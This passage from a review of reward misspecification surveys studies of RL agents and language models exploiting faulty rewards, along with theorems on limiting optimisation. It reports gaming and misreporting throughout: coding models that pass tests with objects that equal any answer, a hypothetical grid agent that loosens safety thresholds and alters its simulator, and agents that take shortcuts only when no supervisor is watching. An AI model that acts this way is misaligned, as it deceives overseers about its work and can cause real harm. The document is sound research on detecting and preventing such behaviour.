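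*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. One task was to copy a sequence. Many rules fit the short sequences in training, and a standard transformer learned a rule that failed completely on longer sequences. The researchers then trained the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols but tuned the activation functions on sequences of 2 to 15. New networks trained from scratch with those functions fixed copied longer sequences more accurately, though still imperfectly. The tuned architecture had, in effect, biased learning toward the more general rule.

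On some other tasks the new functions also removed most of the variation between seeds, so comparisons would need fewer seeds. But the functions were very specific to their tasks, and many did worse than the standard design on other tasks. An architecture chosen to favour one kind of rule may be a poor choice for an agent that has to do many things.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares two whole architectures, transformers and multilayer perceptrons (plain networks with every unit connected to the next layer), trained on artificial data. In one experiment, each example contained five weak clues that each matched the label 60% of the time and one strong clue that always matched it. Each clue was a string of bits. To use a clue, a network had to discover which half of its bits mattered and whether they contained an odd or even number of ones, so longer strings were harder to learn.

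With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to learn the strong clue once it reached 10 bits, or 14 when the weak clues were very short. With unlimited fresh examples, the perceptrons improved, while the transformers often did worse and failed to learn the strong clue when it was long. In a simpler experiment with two clues, though, both architectures always learned to use the better one with at least 80,000 examples.

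Paren ran at least five seeds per setting and more than 50,000 training runs in all. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and also differed in learning rate and regularisation. The tasks had no actions or rewards, so the results can't show which goal an agent would pursue.

### The missing experiment

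None of these studies tests whether changing an agent's architecture, while keeping its reward and training levels fixed, changes the goal it pursues. CoinRun would be a good environment for this test. Researchers could train agents with convolutional networks, attention-based networks and networks with memory, about 100 seeds of each, on the same levels for the same number of steps. They could then move the coin and compare which goals the agents pursue, including only agents that solve the training levels so that incompetence isn't mistaken for a wrong goal.

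In the earlier notation, the quantity to compare between forms $m$ is

$$q(m) = P\big(G_{\text{test}} \ge k \;\big|\; J_r \ge c\big),$$

the share of competent agents, across seeds, that also reach an acceptable standard on the intended goal in the test levels. The networks should be of similar size, because size affects capability, which brings problems of its own under a faulty reward. Starting weights need attention as well. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) tunes the starting weights and learning rate of each architecture before comparing them, and the same precaution would help here.

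The experiment should also vary the share of training levels in which the coin is moved. If the coin were never moved, the experiment could show only a preference for one feature, because a designer who wants the agent to seek the coin and one who wants it to reach the end of the level would use identical training. An architecture that makes agents more likely to seek the coin would then help the first designer and probably harm the second. If the coin were moved in, say, half a percent of the levels, the two designers would give different rewards, and an architecture could help both by making agents learn more from rare exceptions. Researchers could test for this by training one group of agents to reach the coin and another to reach the end, then checking whether the same architecture raises $q$ in both.

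## Agents of different capability given the same faulty reward

A larger network can learn more complicated behaviour, which helps the designer if the reward is right but may help the agent exploit a faulty one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different capability on the same proxy reward and scoring them on a separate true reward. Most of the robot studies had no separate true reward.

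### Four environments and nine faulty rewards

In a traffic simulator like the one described in the first section, the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In an epidemic simulator that uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules each day. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies. In a medical simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.

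Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, each with one of three kinds of fault. Some include everything the designer cares about but weight it wrongly. Others use the wrong measure, such as average speed to judge how well traffic flows. One is too narrow in scope and measures speed only near the merge. For each proxy, the researchers trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

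| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | Kind of fault | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Measure | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
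| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No fall |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Measure | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No fall |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Measure | Gradual fall |

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. Pan and colleagues call a sudden fall a phase transition. Beyond a certain network size, the agent switches to a different behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. Wrong weights caused a fall in one of four cases and wrong measures in three of four, but nine proxies are too few to establish a rule.

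### The car that stops on the ramp

The clearest example is the traffic reward that uses average speed in place of commute time. Agents with small networks slow the highway traffic slightly and let the autonomous car merge, while agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp. The average speed then rises because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer have to brake for merging traffic. But the average commute gets longer because the passengers in the stopped car remain stuck.

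Average speed and average commute time can both rise at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 2 kilometres to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 80 seconds. The average speed of the 21 cars, counting the stopped one as zero, is then 23.8 metres per second instead of 20. But if the stopped car's trip takes more than 500 seconds, the average commute is also longer than if it had merged. One stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, because its speed can't fall below zero, but it can raise the average commute time without limit.

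Braking to a halt is so simple that even a tiny network could probably do it. The network's size may therefore have affected what the agent discovered during training more than what it was able to do.

### Finer control with the same score

Network size is only one measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied the precision of the agent's actions, the quality of its observations and the length of its training.

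Varying the precision of the agent's actions is the clearest test of form, because it changes the available actions without changing the network's size. In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded each acceleration the network output to the nearest multiple of a step size $\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ gave finer control. As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same but the true reward fell.

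Halving $\varepsilon$ keeps every action that was available before and adds new ones between them. An agent with finer control could therefore have copied the coarser agent and matched its proxy and true rewards. Instead, training led it to a policy with about the same proxy reward $J_r$ but a lower true reward $G$. An outer loop that compared the two forms by $J_r$ would have given the safer one almost no advantage, and a designer watching $J_r$ would not have noticed the drop in $G$.

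In the epidemic simulator, the researchers gave the agent better information about the outbreak by randomly testing a larger share of the population. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, but the true reward, which also counts political cost, fell slightly.

Longer training also makes agents more capable, though it is part of the learning process rather than the agent's form. In Riverraid, agents trained on the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement at first improved on both the proxy and the true reward. With further training, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. This was one of the proxies that had caused no fall in true reward when only the network's size changed, so a reward that looks harmless in one test of capability may fail another.

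Apart from network size, Pan and colleagues tested each of these variables in only one environment, so the effects may differ in others. Finer control might do no harm in the insulin task, for example, because more precise doses could help the patient.

### Faulty rewards that did no harm

Under four of the nine proxies, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, and under one of these four it rose. That proxy was the "pacifist" reward in Riverraid, which rewards the agent for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which shooting enemies normally raises. Agents with larger networks steered better, so they shot less and survived much longer. Their scores rose too because the plane earned points for every checkpoint it passed.

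Some agents exploited even this reward by finding a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so the plane survived without firing.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the harmful proxies were bad measures from the start. For each network size, they took one policy from early in training and the one with the highest proxy reward, ran each 30 times, and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward. There was no reward hacking where the correlation was very high. But hacking did occur where it was clearly positive, and only the reward that used average speed in place of commute time had a negative correlation. Training generally weakened the correlation, as it did in the traffic experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues.

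Two of the five harmful cases count as harmful because of a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because strict rules may provoke unrest when hospitals look quiet. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the patient's expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, the price of about 4,200 units, so the safer treatment scored worse. A patient who could easily afford the insulin would probably prefer the larger network's treatment.

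### Language models trained on a faulty reward

The closest recent parallels are studies that train language models of several sizes on the same faulty reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) finds the same pattern. Its models write programs and earn reward for the share of tests passed, but the tests are incomplete and have three loopholes. For example, a program can return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The study counts a solution as a hack if it passes at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete set.

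After training, hacks made up 8% of solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion. All three had the same training budget, so the smallest model might have found the loopholes with more training. At around 7 billion parameters, models from three families ended with hack rates between 45% and 50%, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one family.

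Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse, with larger models hacking the reward less often. Their models are given an image and a question, and should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The faulty reward scores only the form of the response and strongly favours refusals. A much larger model, used as a judge, classed 42.6% of responses as hacks from the model with 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

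Even with 32 billion parameters, a model trained on this reward gave responses that the judge rated worse than the starting model's in 54.9% of comparisons. A better reward, which also checked keywords against reference answers, cut the hack rate at that size to 11.9% and improved the responses on average.

The difficulty of the exploit may explain why the two studies disagree. Fooling a test suite takes some programming skill, which the smallest coding model may have lacked. Any model can refuse a question, so extra capability does little to help a model exploit the reward that way, and may help it keep giving proper answers. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also differ in model family, starting point and definition of a hack.

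A third study had mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small grids. In one grid, the proxy reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the true reward always penalizes it. Two of three training runs at 7 billion parameters reached about 25 on the proxy and 10 on the true reward. At 14 billion, the scores were about 40 and 25, although training stopped before it had fully settled. The larger model still took the shortcut but scored higher on both rewards, as the larger networks did under the pacifist reward.

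In the other grid, a boat earns reward for crossing arrows on a circular track. Models of every size stepped back and forth over one arrow and never completed a lap. At the two largest sizes, this earned about 22 on the proxy and roughly zero on the true reward. Completing laps could have earned close to 50 on both, so the models did poorly even on the proxy. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. They say the models were competent enough to find some reward immediately and then stopped trying alternatives.

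### Finished models with a chance to cheat

Most other recent studies give finished models a task with a loophole and count how often the models exploit it. These comparisons are harder to interpret because the models differ in training as well as capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, declines to infer any general effect of model size from them. The results do show that the relation between capability and hacking depends heavily on the task.

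Cheating tends to rise with capability when no honest solution exists. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any model that passes must have cheated. On tasks from real software projects, more capable models generally cheated more, and OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks with one altered test. On short programming puzzles altered in the same way, it cheated in 2.9%. But the newer Claude models tested cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. A stricter prompt, which is part of the scaffold, cut GPT-5's cheating rate on another set of puzzles from 92% to 1%.

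When an honest solution is possible, stronger models may do better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results. The gap never reached zero, and among the worst runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The gap also includes honest failures, since a weaker agent may build features that work separately but not together.

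In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a model's success rate was only weakly related to how often it cheated. The correlation across the 13 models tested works out to about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and used no exploits, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and used exploits in 11.8% of runs. Training seems to matter more. Two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training had exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%, and the model with the higher rate relied on reinforcement learning in its later training.

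All 13 models cheated more when Thaman made the honest work harder and left the loopholes unchanged. Opus 4.5's cheating rate rose from zero to 1.2%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. A falling rate on a fixed set of tasks can therefore be misleading. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less, though they found no overall trend over time across developers. They warn that the hacking may only have moved to harder tasks.

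The UK's AI Security Institute looked for rule-breaking in its cybersecurity tests, where the legitimate task is itself a kind of hacking. Its report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward-hack more often, but concludes that they do so in more sophisticated ways. Harm could therefore grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stays constant.

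Cheating can also make capability hard to measure. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for this OpenAI model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how the cheating was counted. The model's position on a graph of hacking against capability would therefore vary widely with that choice.

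### Warning signs before a sudden fall

A sudden fall is especially dangerous because results from smaller agents don't predict it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, usually from a small or medium-sized network. They scored each detector by how often it would rank a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The three detectors they report scored as high as 88.9% on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

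Sudden falls can also happen during the training of a single model. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Beigi and colleagues studied most closely, the true score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy score climbed to 0.86. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models' true reward dropped when they began to cheat, while that of others only levelled off.

Beigi and colleagues found an earlier sign by questioning the model during training. They showed it solutions that passed the faulty tests but failed the task, and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass limited tests, and why. Good answers to all three questions became common about 40 training steps before sustained hacking began. Some versions of the model answered well while hacking less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps later, their average hack rate was 37%.

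In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of hacking before training starts. They collected 325 training runs on coding tasks and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. A model that hacked more at the start did not always reach that point sooner. They then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model in eight training set-ups. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

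The method needs earlier runs on the same tasks and a detector for the hack. It can predict when a larger model will start using a known hack, but it would not have predicted the stopped car from runs in which every car merged.

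## When limiting an agent makes a faulty reward safer

If extra capability can help an agent exploit a faulty reward, removing some capability may make the same reward safer. Several theorems address when this works. The simplest ones are about the set of policies an agent can choose from, which depends partly on the agent's form. For example, a robot without an arm has no policies that use one.

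Suppose there are four policies, each with a value on the true reward and a value on the proxy reward.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 3 |

If the agent can use only A, B and C, the proxy is harmless. It gives A and B the same score although B is better, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so an agent that moves to a higher proxy value never lowers the true value. If D is also available, an agent that maximises the proxy will choose it, because D has the highest proxy value and the lowest true value.

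The strict definition of a hackable proxy in the first section comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In symbols, two rewards are hackable if the agent has any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. Because the definition depends on which policies are available, changing the agent's form can make a hackable proxy unhackable without changing the reward. If D is the only policy that needs an arm, removing the arm is enough. If C needs the arm too, removing it leaves only A and B. These earn the same proxy reward, so the designer may get a true value of 1 when 3 was possible.

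### Small sets of policies and large ones

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of policies, whatever the true reward is, some other reward is unhackable with respect to it, distinguishes between at least some of the policies, and does not simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the theorem's conditions. The theorem fails for two policies, because a second reward can only rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them. More generally, it fails if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, all lie on one line.

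The theorem shows that a harmless proxy exists, but the proxy a designer chooses may not be harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If all three rooms matter equally, a reward for cleaning just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for cleaning just the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because it is then worth more than the other two rooms combined.

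The result is much less encouraging for stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. When an agent can use any such policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A useful proxy would therefore have to reproduce the designer's entire ranking. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many situations and actions.

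The four-policy example shows why mixing matters. Suppose D is unavailable, but the agent can choose at random between A and C at the start, picking A 60% of the time. This mixture has a true value of 1.8 and a proxy value of 1.4, while policy B has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 1. The two rewards agreed on how to rank A, B and C, but now the true reward ranks B above the mixture and the proxy ranks it below. Choosing at random at every step is not equivalent to choosing once at the start, but Skalse and colleagues proved that the conclusion still holds. It also holds if the agent uses only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

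This limits how much removing a tool can help under the strict definition. An agent that loses one action but has at least two left can still mix them, so the theorem applies again. The proxy becomes unhackable only if it ranks all the remaining policies correctly, or if one of the rewards gives them all the same value. That could happen if the two rewards differed only in how they scored the robot's use of its arm.

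However, a hackable proxy does not always lead to harm. In the example with mixtures, an agent that fully maximises the proxy still chooses C, the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call the strict definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict. They point out that it gives equal weight to a harmful policy with a high proxy value and an excellent policy with a low one, though training is much less likely to find the second. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. The proxy is then unhackable if the new policy does not earn more proxy reward than the reference while doing worse on the true reward.

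### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extremely capable agent that knows its environment perfectly and always picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. A designer can use such a reward to ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the agent may use methods the designer would never allow.

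One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. The designer could change the reward to rule out this trick, but the researchers argue there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

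To define a catastrophe, they compare the agent with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage.
- The primordial value is the best expected result from a perfectly capable agent that maximises a reward chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of a random neural network might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

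Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be much lower, because an agent that competently pursues an arbitrary goal does more damage than an incompetent one. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and count an expected true value below it as catastrophic.

They also define the attainability of an outcome as the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. A very specific outcome, such as one exact sequence of software requests and test results over the next year, has very low attainability.

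Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward. Let $V$ be the safety threshold, $b$ the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and $a$ the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's expected true value is at least $V$, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[\,V\log_2\frac{V}{b} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-b}\,\right]$$

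bits of information about the true reward. The expression in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/a$ arises because the designer has to choose the reward before knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will typically have to go about a million places down the proxy's ranking to find one it can bring about. The outcomes near the top must therefore be good for about a million places.

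With $V = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $a$ equal to one in a million, the brackets contain

$$0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2 0.505 \approx 2.33 \text{ bits},$$

and the minimum is about 2.33 million bits. The table shows how the answer changes with the two less certain numbers.

| Attainability | $b = 0.01$ | $b = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,330 bits | 5,640 bits |
| One in a million | 2.33 million bits | 5.64 million bits |
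| One in a billion | 2.33 billion bits | 5.64 billion bits |

Collecting 2.33 million bits of information about preferences is harder than storing them, which takes only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A person's choice between two given outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million such choices. A large company could collect that many, although it would be expensive, but it probably couldn't collect 2.33 billion.

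Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, describing one outcome could take terabytes and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the expression in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. With a threshold of 0.5, it reaches a terabyte only if $b$ is about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. Safe outcomes may well be extremely rare in a complicated world, since almost no random arrangement of building blocks is a city. The paper doesn't estimate how rare they are for any real system, so the theorem alone can't establish that a safe reward is unattainable.

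### Assumptions behind the bound

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good provides no information about any other. But real preferences for different outcomes are often related. For example, someone who approves of a year of reliable electricity will also approve of the same year with one line in a log file changed.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups, give every outcome in a group the same true reward, and keep the rewards of different groups independent. The formula stays the same, except that $a$ becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. If an agent can reach some outcome in a group far more often than any single outcome, the minimum shrinks. With groups attainable one time in a thousand, the example above needs 2,330 bits instead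 of 2.33 million.

They doubt that the minimum would shrink so much in practice. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no more attainable than any one of its members. Whether this is realistic depends on how broad the groups are. A group such as "the grid keeps running much as it does today" might be attainable in nearly every environment. Because the formula uses the most attainable group, one such group would reduce the minimum to two or three bits. A safe reward might still be hard to write, but the theorem would no longer rule out a simple one.

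Both theorems also assume that the set of results an agent can bring about is unrelated to the designer's preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a follow-up by the same researchers, gives reasons to doubt this for ordinary agents. People have spent a long time shaping the world to suit themselves, and they evolved to need the oxygen that was already there. A weak agent can reach only states close to the present one, and these are much better than random ones. The theorems therefore do not apply to an agent with few tools, which may be fairly safe under a reward that would be disastrous if given to a stronger agent.

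The follow-up also replaces the primordial value. The researchers defined it in an early version of the first paper, but they now consider that definition problematic because its validity depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve. The new lower reference point is the value of a future that is unrelated to human preferences and generated by the shortest possible computer program, and the upper one is the value of the future without the agent. In a small grid world, these values are 0 and about 7.8, so an agent whose expected value is 3.9 has removed about half the value the future would have had without it. Under the new definitions, catastrophe is a matter of degree, but the information bound in the first paper uses the old ones.

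### Goldilocks' Law

A third theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns an agent under a limit. The agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies by maximising

$$\lambda\,E_P[\text{proxy reward}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The base distribution $P_0$ is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $P$ departs from $P_0$. The optimisation pressure is $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent keeps to $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ grows, the agent gives more weight to the proxy and less to staying close to $P_0$.

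The theorem holds when there are finitely many policies and outcomes and some base policies may turn out better than others. Under these conditions, however few bits the proxy may contain about the true reward, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ make the agent's expected true value exceed the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law because too much pressure leads to catastrophe and no pressure brings no benefit.

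The proxy in the proof is the true reward, scaled down until it carries very little information, plus unrelated random noise. On average, better policies still get a higher proxy reward. When $\lambda$ rises slightly above zero, the agent shifts a little towards policies with a high proxy reward, and its expected true value rises at a rate proportional to how much the true values of the base policies vary.

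The theorem proves that some level of pressure helps, but it gives no way to find that level or to calculate the agent's gain, which could be very small. It also applies to a specially constructed proxy, while a designer's own proxy may have systematic rather than random errors. If a proxy tends to favour the worse policies in the base distribution, even the lightest pressure does harm.

### A railway junction

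*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 to only train 2 turning, 0.4 to only train 1 turning, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. A faulty proxy assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash a 1.

More generally, when people consider no state perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it scores only one state wrongly. Catastrophic here means that optimising the proxy without limit leads to the worst possible state. Perfect states provide some protection, because a catastrophic proxy would have to undervalue all of them as well as overvalue a bad state. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a typical proxy with one error is catastrophic.

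The junction also shows how an agent behaves under a limit like the one in Goldilocks' Law. The agent's probability of choosing a result is proportional to

$$p_0(x)\,e^{\lambda g(x)},$$

where $p_0(x)$ is the base policy's probability of result $x$ and $g(x)$ is its proxy value. The table gives the average true value for two invented base policies. The careful one causes a crash 1% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other results. The random one chooses all four results equally often.

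| Optimisation pressure $\lambda$ | Careful base policy | Random base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With the careful base policy, moderate pressure helps because the proxy is accurate for the results that usually occur, but strong enough pressure makes the crash almost certain. With the random base policy, crashes are common enough that any increase in pressure makes the results worse. Staying close to a base policy is therefore only as safe as that policy.

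An engineer can instead remove a capability. If the engineer locks train 1's switch in the straight position, only the results worth 0.9 and 0.7 remain, and the faulty proxy scores both correctly. The agent will then choose the result worth 0.9 however hard it maximises the proxy. The engineer doesn't have to find the right level of pressure, but does have to know which capability to remove. Locking the switch also means the agent can't steer train 1 around a fallen tree on the straight track.

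The two methods also leave different risks. An agent that stays close to its base policy keeps every capability and could still cause a crash. Locking the switch prevents this crash, but the agent is free to exploit any other fault in the reward with its remaining capabilities. Developers of language models keep a model close to its pretrained version during later training, or stop training early. Both of these practices limit how the policy changes but don't restrict the model's tools.

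Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer that uses the top quarter of the careful base policy's options by proxy value would cause a crash 4% of the time and send both trains straight 96% of the time, for an average value of 0.86. With the random policy as its base, the top quarter consists entirely of crashes.

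### When a limit fails, and how to set one

A penalty for departing from the base policy can also fail because of rare but enormous errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards learned from human feedback. If large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), a weak enough penalty lets the best policies reach very high true value. If they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn unlimited proxy reward but do no more good than the base policy.

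Suppose a language model gives a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the proxy reward overrates that answer by a million points. If training raises the answer's frequency to 1%, the average proxy reward rises by about 10,000 points. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is only about 0.12 bits, because the other 99% of answers need not change. A penalty on that divergence would therefore do little to discourage the change, even though users get no benefit from it.

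The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be. The proof of Goldilocks' Law uses normally distributed noise, which is light-tailed, so it covers the favourable case. Even for heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues show that the policy may fail to improve on the base policy, which is much less serious than a catastrophe.

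Finding a suitable limit is a separate problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from a method that penalises actions which greatly change an agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, since such actions are likely to have large effects on the true goal too. Earlier versions used a fixed penalty. The new method adjusts the penalty while the agent is running and comes with guarantees on how often the agent violates the limit. This is closer to a usable procedure than a proof that some level exists, but the guarantees are useful only if the harms that matter count as violations.

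Another possible limit is how far ahead the agent plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents with a correct reward but a faulty model of their environment, and finds that these models nearly always rank some policies in the wrong order. The mistakes are smaller when the agent plans less far ahead. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the model's probability for any next event is off by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the agent looks about 10 steps ahead, the model cannot rate one policy more than about 0.1 points above another that is in fact better by more than about 0.1 points, out of a possible 10. At 100 steps, the limit is about 10 points out of 100. But the comparison gives little weight to anything beyond the chosen horizon, so the guarantee does not cover damage that appears later.

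### What limits cost

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who cannot find an unhackable reward should restrict the available policies, limit optimisation or use methods that do not maximise a reward, such as imitating people. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone uses it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies an older result from economics, that workers neglect whatever their employer cannot easily measure. It argues that hacking is inevitable whenever the evaluation covers fewer aspects of a task than the designer cares about. On that view, better rewards can reduce the need to limit agents but cannot remove it.

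The main argument against limits is that they reduce what an agent can do for its users. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and describe reducing risk without sacrificing capability as an open problem. The loss is greatest for the tasks that make advanced AI attractive, because an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour is unlikely to discover a cure that no one has thought of. Removing a tool has a narrower effect, which depends on how often the tool is needed. A coding agent without network access loses little on a task that uses only local files, but may fail completely on one that needs a new library.

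Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. A company that restricts its agent may lose customers to one that does not, while the harm from an unrestricted agent may fall on everyone. One company's restraint then does little to reduce the overall danger. A forum post, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists the ways in which humanity might avoid a disaster if dangerously advanced AI is possible. Well-enforced laws could stop it, one organisation or a small group could stop it, everyone could choose not to build it, or everyone who builds it could use a design that avoids the danger. Safe designs alone are enough only in the last case. This argument is about very dangerous systems. For ordinary products, a restriction may be an advantage, since a business may prefer a coding agent that cannot delete its database.

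### Learning preferences during use

Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid some of these drawbacks by continuing to update the reward while the agent works. The designer can give feedback after seeing what the agent does. The agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may be able to infer some preferences from its surroundings.

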